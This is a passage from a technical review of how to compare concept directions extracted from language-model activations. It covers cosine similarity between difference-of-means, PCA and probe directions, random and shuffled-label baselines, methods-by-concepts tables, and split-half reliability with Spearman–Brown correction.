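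| Politeness | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 18 of 36 | Difference of means, PCA | 0.267 |
| Agreeableness | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 of 32 | Difference of means, PCA | −0.333 |
| Agreeableness | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 18 of 36 | Difference of means, PCA | 0.239 |

The ten newer cosines range from 0.08 to 0.54, ignoring minus signs, which may be arbitrary. Their median is about 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. For sentiment, the same pair of methods gives a cosine of 0.95 in one study and 0.21 or 0.54 in the other.

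The two studies differ in the model, the layer, the prompts and the token position, so comparing them can't show which difference lowers the cosine. The prompts are a likely cause. PCA finds whatever varies most, and in 50 pairs of different prompts that may well be the topic or the wording rather than the trait. If so, the cosine of 0.08 for truthfulness in Llama means that truthfulness was not the main source of variation in those prompts, and the model may still have a truthfulness direction.

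Both studies apply PCA to the activations themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues remove the mean difference before applying PCA, so their results would not belong in the same table.

### Difference of means and logistic probes on larger models

Many recent papers use both difference of means and logistic probes but seldom print the cosine between the two directions. The only value printed in these studies is the 0.991 from GPT-2 small.

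*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) extracts directions for deception, sycophancy and the recognition of high-stakes situations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It uses the two methods with different ways of combining tokens, which gives five directions per behaviour, and plots the cosines between them. Only some of these cosines isolate the effect of the method, since others also compare different ways of combining tokens. The logistic probes also use standardised activations, so their weights need converting back to the original scale before they are compared with other directions.

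*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) plots cosines between methods at every layer of LLaMA-2 Chat 7B and 13B for two concepts, truthfulness and utility (how pleasant a situation is for the person in it). Plotting every layer avoids having to choose one, but the datasets are small. The truthfulness directions come from six question-and-answer examples, and the utility directions from 20 or 50 pairs of scenarios. With six examples, sampling noise could account for much of any disagreement between methods.

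Other papers compare the methods only by how well they classify. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements, including difference of means and logistic regression. On held-out statements about animals, all four reached an AUROC of 1.0 in Llama-3.1-8B. The gaps between probes became negligible in the more capable models they tested. Equal AUROCs don't establish that the probes found the same direction, as the restaurant reviews showed.

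In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) compared truth probes on Llama-2 7B, using science questions with proposed answers. When they trained the probes on the questions and answers alone, the best logistic probe, from layer 16, was 93% accurate, and the best difference of means, from layer 19, was 89% accurate. A cosine between these two vectors would mean little because they come from different layers. The logistic probes also learned from the difference between the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of each answer, while the difference of means used the activations of each version directly.

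*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* extracted directions with more than one method but reports only how well each method agrees with itself. A reader who has the code can compute the missing cosine between methods in a few lines.

### Other pairs, and cosines that answer a different question

Clustering has even less coverage, since the only figures in these studies are for k-means on GPT-2 small. None of the studies gives cosines between methods for emotions such as fear or anger. For deception, there are only the plots by Bajwa and Poesio.

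The evidence conflicts on how closely directions trained to change the output align with differences of means. For sentiment, the direction found by DAS had a cosine of 0.87 with the difference of means. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports absolute cosines of at most 0.04 between optimised vectors and differences of means on all three models.

Zaigrajew and colleagues found cosines above 0.99 between three methods for image models, but the three have equivalent formulas, so these cosines don't belong in a comparison of methods.

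Other published cosines compare two concepts. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the cosine between an "is true" direction and an "is false" direction, averaged over 16 models. If truth and falsehood were two ends of one axis, the cosine would be about −1, but the measured values are less negative. The kind of probe that generalised better gave the less negative cosine. This is indirect evidence that the methods disagree, because two probes that found the same directions for both concepts would give the same cosine. However, the values come from the best-performing layer, and if that layer differs between probes, this could explain some of the gap.

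## Chance levels and control concepts

The lowest of the ten newer cosines, 0.084 for truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, is small, but two random directions in that model's 4,096-dimensional activation space seldom have a cosine beyond 0.03. Whether 0.084 counts as agreement depends on the cosine expected between unrelated directions, which changes a lot with the definition of "unrelated".

### Two random directions

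Let u be a fixed direction of length 1, and let v be a random one, with every orientation equally likely. Their cosine is u·v. Rotating the coordinate axes changes no cosine, so rotate them until u points along the first axis. The cosine is then v₁, the first entry of v. Positive and negative values of v₁ are equally likely, so its mean is 0. The squares of the d entries of v add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d:

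E[cos²] = E[v₁²] = 1/d

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. When d is large, its distribution is close to a bell curve, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine within two standard deviations of zero. The last three columns of the table give each cosine's distance from zero in standard deviations.

| Dimensions d | Example | 1/√d | Cosine 0.1 | Cosine 0.3 | Cosine 0.8 |
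|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 small | 0.036 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 22 |
| 2,304 | Gemma-2 2B | 0.021 | 4.8 | 14 | 38 |
| 4,096 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.016 | 6.4 | 19 | 51 |

The cosine between two random directions exceeds 0.1 in absolute value about once in 180 draws in GPT-2 small, and less than once in a billion in Llama-3.1-8B. A cosine of 0.1 means that only 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other, compared with 9% for 0.3 and 64% for 0.8. In a large model, a cosine of 0.1 can therefore be far beyond chance but still too small to matter.

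Some published cosines are close to the chance level. Tigges and colleagues included a random direction, and its cosines with their sentiment directions were 0.005 to 0.024, all less than one standard deviation from zero. Optimised vectors and differences of means had absolute cosines of at most 0.04, which is about two standard deviations from zero in a model with a few thousand dimensions and hard to distinguish from chance.

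The formula also works for directions in a model's weights, where d is the number of trained parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses it for weights and stresses that the chance level is a distribution rather than a single value. Comparing a cosine with chance therefore requires knowing the spread around zero.

### The best match out of many

A search raises the chance level. The probability that one random cosine exceeds t is roughly exp(−dt²/2). Among N random candidates, the expected number above t is N times that, and the best match lies near the t at which this number falls to 1. Solving for t gives

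t ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) compares a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B with the original model. K trained SAEs on what the fine-tuning added to the activations, then found the closest vector to each decoder vector in Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for the original model. Both dictionaries have 16,384 latents, and the activations have 3,584 dimensions. The cosine between each decoder vector and its closest match averaged about 0.071. K compares this with an expected value of about 0 for random vectors and concludes that the alignment is weak but not zero.

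The expected cosine for one random pair is zero, but each of K's figures is the highest of 16,384 cosines. The formula gives 0.074 for the expected maximum, which is slightly too high at this size. The exact expected maximum and the median are both about 0.066. K's medians range from 0.0655 to 0.0671, so a typical latent from the fine-tuned model matches the original dictionary no better than a random vector would.

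K's mean is slightly above 0.066 because a few latents match very well. Roughly 40 to 100 latents (0.2% to 0.6%) have a best cosine of at least 0.3, which is 18 standard deviations from zero, so these matches are not due to chance. Two or three of them exceed 0.7.

This is consistent with K's main conclusion that the fine-tuning adds features the original dictionary doesn't contain. But the chance-level cosines could also arise because an SAE starts training from random vectors, and a latent that hardly ever becomes active may stay close to its starting point. K also acknowledges that it lacks a comparison between two SAEs trained independently on the original model, which would show how high the best-match cosines are when both dictionaries describe the same activations.

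K's second measure, the average principal angle, also needs a baseline. Principal angles generalise the angle between two vectors to two subspaces, here the ones spanned by each dictionary's 256 leading directions. K found an average of 74 degrees and took it as confirmation that the dictionaries are separate. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of the same space would average about 77 degrees, so K's subspaces are slightly closer together than random ones.

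*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compares the cosine similarities between decoder vectors with those between an equal number of random vectors, and finds that high similarities are slightly more common among the decoder vectors.

The chance level grows slowly with the number of vectors searched. In 4,096 dimensions, the expected highest cosine similarity to a given direction is about 0.062 among 16,384 random vectors and 0.076 among a million. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) cites a theorem that all the angles between N random vectors approach 90 degrees as the dimension d grows, provided that ln N stays small compared with d.

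Picking the best match from several candidates also raises the chance level. In GPT-2 small, the best of ten principal components, with either sign allowed, has a cosine similarity of about 0.07 by chance. Reporting the best of 32 layers raises the chance level too, but by less than 32 independent attempts would, because neighbouring layers are similar.

### Why random directions are too easy a control

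The formula 1/√d assumes that every orientation is equally likely, but activations vary much more along some directions than others. Directions extracted from them tend to share those high-variance components.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computes vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B by taking the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracting the average activation for 100 ordinary words. The cosines between different concepts have a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. Cosines between random vectors would have a standard deviation of 0.014 in the model's 5,376 dimensions, and would reach 0.281 only in a space of about 13 dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 between two of the concept vectors is therefore 22 standard deviations above the mean for random vectors, but only about one above the mean for different concepts.

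Two directions need little overlap to have a cosine of 0.3 or −0.3. This happens when each has 30% of its squared length along one shared axis and they have nothing else in common. The cosine is positive if they point the same way along that axis and negative if they point opposite ways. The shared axis may come from the prompts. *HyperSteer* (2025), which trains a network to generate steering vectors, attributes some of the similarity between its vectors for different concepts to shared prompt templates and linguistic structure.

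The problem is worse for raw activations, which usually lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* that two random activations from the same kind of input have a cosine of about 0.75 in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. They subtract the overall mean before comparing activations. A difference of means doesn't need this correction, because subtracting one class mean from the other cancels the common mean.

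A direction made from the average activation of one class alone includes whatever all activations have in common, which can make directions for different concepts look similar. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found no negative cosines between opposite emotions in any model it tested. It used 20 emotionally neutral sentences to measure how similar activations are regardless of emotion. This baseline was 0.845 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. In Gemma-3 the similarity was 0.988, so nearly all the vectors pointed the same way. In such a model, a cosine of 0.9 between "happy" and "sad" is little evidence that the model represents the two emotions similarly.

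Zeng and colleagues also compared differences of means from text with those from images. For five of their eight concepts, including happy versus sad, the cosine between the text and image vectors was 0.14 to 0.60, while cosines for random directions stayed within ±0.03. These text and image vectors are therefore related, but the relation may not be specific to each concept, since a text vector for "happy" and an image vector for "clean" might both contain a component for pleasantness. Comparing each text vector with the image vectors for the other seven concepts would test this.

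### Shuffled labels

A better control than a random vector is a direction that the same method extracts from the same activations after the labels have lost their meaning. The researcher assigns the labels to the texts at random, extracts the directions again and recomputes the cosine. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) uses this procedure to compare directions for emotional meaning across languages. After n shuffles, the p-value is

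p = (1 + number of shuffles with a cosine at least as high as the real one) / (n + 1)

The 1 in the numerator keeps p from being zero. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

When both methods use the same texts, the labels can be shuffled separately for each method or once for both. With separate shuffles, the cosine shows how much the two directions agree because of the shape of the activations. With a shared shuffle, both methods fit the same accidental difference between the groups, so the cosine shows how closely the methods agree when there is no concept to find. A difference of means and a logistic probe may agree quite well under a shared shuffle, in which case a high cosine with the real labels is largely due to the similarity of the methods.

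Shuffled labels can undermine a result that random directions support. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Eftekharizadeh then fitted directions for the answer named in that sentence and intervened on them while the model explained its choice. In the strongest case, the effect clearly exceeded the effect of random directions matched to the geometry of the activations, in all three repetitions. But a direction fitted by the same procedure with shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. This experiment measured a change in the model's output rather than a cosine, but the random control has the same weakness.

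The range that shuffling produces also has to be computed separately for each comparison. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) ran 100 shuffles for directions that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Under shuffling, its test statistic ranged from about −0.15 to 0.14 for one model and pair of datasets, and from −0.09 to 0.07 for another.

The toy model shows how much the two controls can differ. Its texts have a variance of 1 horizontally and 16 vertically, and the difference of means for concept A is (1, 4). Suppose a second method finds a direction whose cosine with (1, 4) is at least 0.9 in absolute value. A random direction in the plane matches (1, 4) this closely 29% of the time, which is high because the plane has only two dimensions. A difference of means with shuffled labels does so 66% of the time, because it tends to point up or down,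 where the texts vary most, and (1, 4) is only 14 degrees from vertical.

For concept B, whose difference of means is (4, 1), the random figure is still 29%, but the shuffled figure is 18%. The random control sets the chance level too low for A and too high for B because it ignores the shape of the activation cloud.

Shuffling can also give a misleading control, because by chance one shuffled group will contain more of the real positive examples than the other. If the fractions of real positives in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, the difference between the group means includes (p₁ − p₂)(μ₊ − μ₋), which points along the real direction. *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations* (2021) gives an example with a strong class difference and a large imbalance, where the shuffled direction is only 8 degrees from the real one. The control then appears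 to capture the concept, which makes a real result seem ordinary.

Giving both shuffled groups equal shares of real positives removes this term, but it makes the control slightly too lenient if the classes don't differ. In the toy model, this change lowers the figure for A only from 66% to 63%, because most of the closeness comes from the vertical spread.

### Unrelated concepts and shared components

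Shuffling the labels removes the concept difference between the two classes, but it also removes other differences, such as length or tone. Directions for other concepts keep those differences. If difference of means gives politeness and football directions with a cosine of 0.4, then a cosine of 0.4 between two methods' politeness directions is weak evidence that both represent politeness.

The control concepts should use the same prompt format, layer, token position and number of texts as the concept under study. Researchers can extract hundreds of control directions without writing new texts by using the stories released with *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026). The paper used language models to write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception, for about $0.48 per pair.

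Some of the controls should be close to the concept, to show how specific the direction is, and some should be far from it, to show what the method produces for any concept. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared probe directions for 16 concepts in four categories. Concepts in the same category had more similar directions, especially the kinds of sports event. In the Llama-2 models, "island" was closer to "bird" and "fish" than to "insect" and "cat". Such similarities may reflect what the model knows, so a high cosine with a nearby concept doesn't necessarily mean the method is faulty.

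When unrelated concepts have high cosines, removing a shared component may help. For a known nuisance direction r of length 1, such as sentence length, the corrected direction is

u′ = u − (u·r)r

scaled back to length 1. The effect on a cosine is easy to calculate. If u and v have components a and b along r, that direction alone contributes ab to their cosine. Two directions with components of 0.5 share 0.25 through sentence length. At the 0.15 limit that *Concept Direction Reliability* set for the absolute cosine with length, the contribution would be at most about 0.02.

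If the nuisance isn't known, researchers can subtract the average of all the concept directions instead. This can remove part of the concept, because the average of a set of mostly pleasant traits may well be pleasantness. It also creates negative cosines, especially when there are few concepts. Subtracting the average from c perpendicular directions of equal length gives every pair a cosine of −1/(c − 1), which is −0.5 for three concepts and −0.05 for 21.

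### The methods-by-concepts table

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix collects these comparisons in one table, with a row and a column for each combination of method and concept. Each cell holds the cosine between the row's direction and the column's direction. Each diagonal cell holds the cosine between a direction and the one that the same method finds for the same concept on new data, which sampling noise keeps below 1.

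The following example uses invented numbers for three concepts and two methods, difference of means ("Means") and a logistic probe ("Probe"). Bold cells compare the two methods on the same concept.

| | Means: truth | Means: sentiment | Means: formality | Probe: truth | Probe: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means: sentiment | 0.30 | | | | |
| Means: formality | 0.35 | 0.42 | | | |
| Probe: truth | **0.64** | 0.18 | 0.21 | | |
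| Probe: sentiment | 0.10 | **0.68** | 0.14 | 0.06 | |
| Probe: formality | 0.20 | 0.24 | **0.34** | 0.12 | 0.08 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) applies the matrix to methods for assessing physical strain at work and explains how to read it. The diagonal values should be the highest in the matrix. Each bold value should be clearly above chance and higher than the other values in its row and column that compare the same two methods on different concepts. It should also be higher than the values for different concepts under the same method, which is usually the hardest condition to meet.

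Truth and sentiment pass in this example, but formality doesn't. The two methods' formality directions have a cosine of 0.34, which would be 22 standard deviations above zero in 4,096 dimensions and is higher than any cosine between the two methods on different concepts. But the formality direction from difference of means has a cosine of 0.35 with the same method's truth direction and 0.42 with its sentiment direction, so the two formality directions are no more alike than directions for different concepts from one method.

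Sentence length accounts for all of the non-bold values here. Suppose that, in the order of the table, the three difference-of-means directions have components of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 along the sentence-length direction, and the three probes have components of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. If we remove these components, the cosines between different concepts all become 0. The bold values become 0.59 for truth, 0.71 for sentiment and 0.09 for formality, so nearly all of the apparent agreement on formality came from sentence length.

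*EviDial* (2026), which studies automated assessments of depression, reports a matrix of this kind, with correlations instead of cosines. The matrix covers nine symptoms and five assessment protocols. The average correlation was 0.738 for the same symptom across protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms within one protocol. Subtracting each participant's mean lowered these to 0.620 and −0.069, so most of the agreement between protocols remained, but the similarity between different symptoms disappeared.

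An average can hide a single failure, so each concept needs checking separately. For example, Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A direction may likewise be closer to the directions for another concept than to those for its own.

Small tables can't support a strong statistical claim. One test shuffles the concept names on one method's directions and checks how often the average of the bold cells is at least as high as before. Three concepts allow only six orderings, so p can't fall below 1/6, however clear the pattern. Five concepts allow 120 orderings. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) used a related test on four directions, split into two pairs. Only three different splits exist, so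 the smallest possible p was 1/3. All four models reached that minimum because the directions that should have been closer together were closer in every model, but the test could not show that this was more than chance.

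## How reproducible each direction is on its own

The diagonal of a methods-by-concepts table shows how closely each method's vectors agree when it is rerun on new texts. These values limit the agreement between methods in the rest of the table. If a method returns a noticeably different vector for each new sample of texts, a second method has no stable vector to match, even when both estimate the same direction.

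A simple model gives the size of this limit. Suppose that every extracted direction is a fixed target plus noise from the particular texts, and let ρ be the expected cosine between one estimate and its target. In thousands of dimensions, the noise in two independent estimates is nearly perpendicular, so the expected cosine between them is ρ × ρ. Call this r, the method's agreement with itself. Two methods A and B with the same target then have an expected cosine of ρ_A × ρ_B, which equals

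√(r_A × r_B)

If repeated estimates from method A have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and those from method B have a cosine of 0.4, then the cosine between A's and B's directions should be about 0.6 when noise is the only difference between them. A researcher who compares that 0.6 with 1 will wrongly conclude that the methods find different directions.

### Split-half agreement

To estimate r, researchers randomly split the texts in half, extract a direction from each half with the same method, and take the cosine between the two directions. They average over many random splits because the cosine from a single split can be unusually high or low by chance.

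Related texts have to stay in the same half. If four contrast pairs concern the same hotel booking and two land in each half, anything peculiar to hotel bookings enters both directions and raises the cosine between them. Texts by one author or recordings of one voice cause the same problem when split.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured the effect of shared voices on emotion directions in a speech model. It built each direction from five of ten speakers and compared it with directions built from the other five. The "angry" directions from the two groups had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, while "angry" and "surprise" had a cosine of 0.60. For "happy" the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. Only "sad" was clearly distinct, with a cosine between groups that was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. When all ten speakers contributed to every direction, about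 a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the shared voices.

### The noise in a difference of means

For a difference of means, we can predict the split-half agreement from theory. Let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the true difference, estimated from n texts per class. If Σ is the covariance of the activations within a class, the noise in each estimated class mean has covariance Σ/n. The estimated difference is therefore δ + ε, where the noise ε has covariance 2Σ/n and expected squared length 2 tr Σ / n. The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances along all the axes.

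Now take two estimates from separate texts. Their inner product is

(δ + ε₁)·(δ + ε₂) = ‖δ‖² + δ·ε₂ + ε₁·δ + ε₁·ε₂

The last three terms average to zero. The expected squared length of each estimate is ‖δ‖² + 2 tr Σ / n, and dividing by it gives

E[cos] ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2 tr Σ / n)

The approximation replaces each estimate's length with its typical value, which works well when the noise spreads over many dimensions.

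Suppose ‖δ‖ = 1 and tr Σ = 50. With 100 texts per class, the noise term is 2 × 50 / 100 = 1, and the expected cosine is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. With 1,000 texts per class, the noise term is 0.1 and the expected cosine is 0.91. In a split-half test, n is the number of texts per class in each half, so an expected cosine of 0.5 requires 200 texts per class in total.

The formula doesn't account for the direction of the noise, which affects reproducibility in the toy model. Both concepts there have ‖δ‖² = 17, and tr Σ is 1 + 16 = 17, so with 50 texts per class the formula gives 0.96 for each. The actual values are about 0.97 for concept B and above 0.99 for concept A. Most of the noise is vertical. A's difference of means, (1, 4), is nearly vertical too, so the noise mostly changes its length. B's difference of means, (4, 1), is closer to horizontal, so the noise changes its direction more. In a real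 model, a concept that lies along a high-variance direction should also be more reproducible than the formula predicts.

Noise also makes the estimated difference too long. In the example with ‖δ‖ = 1, its typical length is √2 ≈ 1.41 with 100 texts per class and √1.1 ≈ 1.05 with 1,000. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, for steering vectors, the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank and steering improved as the number of examples grew.

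If the classes have different sizes, the noise term becomes tr Σ × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋), so most of the noise comes from the smaller class. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a related result for directions that separate a fixed set of concept examples from N random ones. The variance of the difference of means falls as 1/N, and the paper's two other classifiers converge at the same rate. But adding random examples doesn't reduce the noise from the concept examples. With ‖δ‖ = 1, tr Σ = 50 and ten positive texts, the expected cosine is 0.09 with ten negative texts and 0.17 with an unlimited number.

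The formula counts independent texts, so many versions of one example add little. *[b] = [d]* (2026) extracted vectors from speech models for features of speech sounds. A vector from one fixed pair of sounds had a cosine of around 0.5 with the vector from the full dataset, about the same as a vector from four samples had. Two sounds often differ in several features, and repeating the pair also repeats the differences in features other than the intended one.

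### How single pairs scatter around the mean

With contrast pairs, the noise term is tr Σ_Δ / n, where Σ_Δ is the covariance of the differences within pairs. This is smaller than 2 tr Σ / n when the two members of a pair share a topic, because the shared part cancels. The more the differences vary from pair to pair, the more pairs are needed for a stable direction.

Braun measured this scatter on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, Braun computed the cosine between each of 250 pair differences and their mean. In the datasets where adding the mean difference changed the model's answers most effectively, the individual differences lay close to the mean. In the least steerable datasets, they were widely spread, and some were perpendicular to the mean.

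Braun also computed the mean from random subsets and compared it with the mean from 500 pairs. In most datasets the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, and it rose faster in the more steerable ones. These cosines overstate reproducibility because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. With m of the N pairs in the subset, and x = tr Σ_Δ / ‖δ‖², the noise model gives an expected cosine of

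√((1 + x/N) / (1 + x/m))

If the direction from 150 of a dataset's 500 pairs has a cosine of exactly 0.95 with the direction from all 500, then x ≈ 24. Directions from two separate sets of 150 pairs would then have a cosine of about 0.86 with each other, and directions from two separate sets of 50 would have a cosine of about 0.67. A single pair's direction would have a cosine of only 0.2 with the true direction, so the mean can be fairly stable even when the individual pairs are widely scattered.

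The ten cosines between difference of means and PCA for Llama and Qwen also came from 50 pairs per trait, so the 50-pair value of 0.67 helps interpret them. If those traits were about as noisy as this dataset, a noiseless method that found the same underlying direction would have a cosine of √0.67 ≈ 0.82 with the difference of means. The median published cosine was about 0.25, which is too low for noise in the difference of means alone to explain. PCA adds noise of its own, but measuring how much would require repeating it on other texts.

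### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* measures split-half agreement for directions in language models. Each language has 100 contrast pairs of a pleased message and an annoyed one, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. The main comparison uses texts that native speakers wrote without seeing the English versions. The study used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement at that layer. Each of 100 random splits put seven topics in one half and eight in the other, so the two directions came from 28 and 32 pairs.

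The table shows the agreement for difference of means at the final token. The last column shows how accurately a logistic probe at the same layer, trained on the ten layer-selection topics, classified Yoruba messages. Chance is 50%.

| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba | Probe accuracy, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 | 0.703 | 0.101 | 62.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 | 0.762 | 0.399 | 68.3% |
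| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 | 0.598 | 0.185 | 62.5% |
| AfroLlama | 0.737 | 0.589 | 0.329 | 74.2% |

English ranked above Hausa, and Hausa above Yoruba, in every model. The researchers repeated the procedure with twenty different splits of the topics into selection and evaluation sets, and this order held in all 77 cases where every language had a usable layer. With activations averaged over tokens, it held in 56 of 65.

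The individual agreement values are much less certain than their order. For Yoruba in E2B, agreement ranged from −0.117 to 0.275 across the divisions. If the true value is 0.101, the noise formula implies that Yoruba would need about fifty times as many texts to reach the English value of 0.852. If the true value is zero, adding texts would not raise the agreement.

The study doesn't establish why directions are less reproducible in Yoruba. The models split Yoruba words into more tokens (2.6 to 2.9 per word, against 1.14 in English) and have probably seen far less Yoruba text in training, but three languages are too few to separate these explanations. In each language, three authors wrote on separate topics, so a split by topic partly reflects differences between writers.

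High agreement can also be misleading. At layer 2 of AfroLlama, the "sentiment" direction from averaged Yoruba activations was really a sentence-length direction, but its agreement was 0.943, higher than any value in the table. Without the check on length, the procedure would have selected that layer. Splitting by topic doesn't prevent this, since every topic has longer and shorter messages.

### Probe weights are less stable than their accuracy

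The same study compared difference of means with logistic probe weights, fitting both to the same halves and converting the weights to the original coordinates. Difference of means had the higher split-half agreement in all 23 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in 17. The median agreement was 0.52 for difference of means and 0.18 for probe weights. For E2B in English, the values were 0.858 and 0.516. The layers favoured difference of means (see the second section), and the study tried only one penalty strength. A stronger penalty or another layer might narrow the gap.

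Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, report a similar ranking with far more data. They copied activations from a model's written reasoning into runs without reasoning, and trained probes to predict which ones led to the right answer. They fitted each of 150 probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and took the lowest cosine between any two of the five versions. The median of these lowest cosines was 0.99 for difference of means. For probe weights, it was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

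Any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, so this isn't a split-half test. Under the noise model, a cosine of 0.82 between such versions corresponds to only about 0.3 between versions with separate training sets, and 0.99 corresponds to 0.96. Both estimates are somewhat pessimistic because they use the lowest of ten cosines. Probe weights also may not follow the model exactly.

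Unstable weights can still classify well because even an inaccurate direction can separate two classes in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose again that ‖δ‖ = 1 and tr Σ = 50, with the variance spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. The standard deviation along any direction is then √(50/4,096) ≈ 0.11, so the class means are nine standard deviations apart. An estimate from 100 texts per class has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true direction. The means are still more than six standard deviations apart along the estimated direction, so the classifier is almost perfect, but two such estimates from separate samples would have a cosine of only about 0.5.

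*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that solves puzzles such as mazes. Several probes on the maze task reached 78% to 85% accuracy, but their directions changed with the random seed.

Many studies of probes trained on small samples report only classification performance. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average compared with a balanced set. These results support using such probes as detectors, but they don't show that training on ten other positive examples would give similar weights. A researcher who wants to compare these probes with other directions by cosine similarity would have to check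 that first.

Resampling the same texts can make a direction look more reproducible than it is. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes on 32 pairs in 2,048 dimensions and recognised that the directions could be noisy even if accuracy was not. It therefore drew 32 pairs with replacement 200 times, retrained the probe each time, and called a direction stable if its average cosine with the original was above 0.8. For a difference of means, resampling gives a cosine of about 0.71 even when the pairs contain no shared direction, because the resampled vector and the original contain the same noise. A cosine of 0.8 then corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.44 between directions from separate samples. Probe weights may behave differently, but the resampled and original probes also share texts.

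### Correcting a cosine for unreliability

Split-half agreement describes directions from half of the data, while researchers normally compare directions from all of it. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how reliable a test would be at twice its length, converts one into the other:

g(r) = 2r / (1 + r)

For a difference of means it follows from the noise formula, because doubling n halves the noise term. The expected cosine between two methods that share a target is then

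h = √(g(r_A) × g(r_B))

For E2B in English, the agreement of 0.858 for difference of means becomes 2 × 0.858 / 1.858 = 0.924, and the 0.516 for probe weights becomes 0.681. The square root of their product, h, is about 0.79, which is the expected cosine between the two results even if both methods estimate the same direction. Dividing an observed cosine by h estimates what it would be without noise. An observed 0.60 would become 0.76, which is still below 1, so the directions the two methods target would really differ.

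Raw split-half reliabilities are easy to confuse with Spearman–Brown values. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the correction to correlations for several tasks and reports using Spearman–Brown values for some rows and raw split-half values for others. In one row, correcting with raw reliabilities of 0.708 and 0.391 raised the correlation from 0.328 to 0.62. Using the Spearman–Brown values would have raised it to 0.48.

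The correction assumes that each method's noise averages to zero around a fixed target and shrinks with more data as the noise in a mean does. Probe weights may not satisfy this, because the penalty can pull them towards a different target as the sample grows. Even without noise, their target can differ from the difference of means. *Concept Direction Reliability* warns that its reference score is not a strict upper bound.

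The least realistic assumption is that the two methods make independent errors. Two methods fitted to the same texts share much of their error, so their cosine can be well above 0.79 without showing anything about the model. The same study gives a clear example. It translated native Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared the sentiment directions from the original and back-translated messages. All 15 cosines exceeded the reference score, by as much as 0.30. The 0.991 cosine between difference of means and the logistic probe in GPT-2 small has the same weakness, since both methods used the same adjectives.

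Fitting the two methods to different halves of the data avoids the problem. A researcher can extract the difference of means from one half and the probe from the other, swap the halves, and average the two cosines over many splits. Each direction comes from only half of the data, so the reference is √(r_A × r_B), with no Spearman–Brown step. For E2B in English, that is √(0.858 × 0.516) ≈ 0.67.

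## Cosines weighted by the covariance of the activations

Two probes can have a low cosine even when their scores agree. The ordinary cosine counts every dimension of activation space equally, but activations hardly vary along most of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B and found that the activations in its data effectively occupied fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights along the other dimensions barely affect its scores, so the training texts do little to determine those weights.

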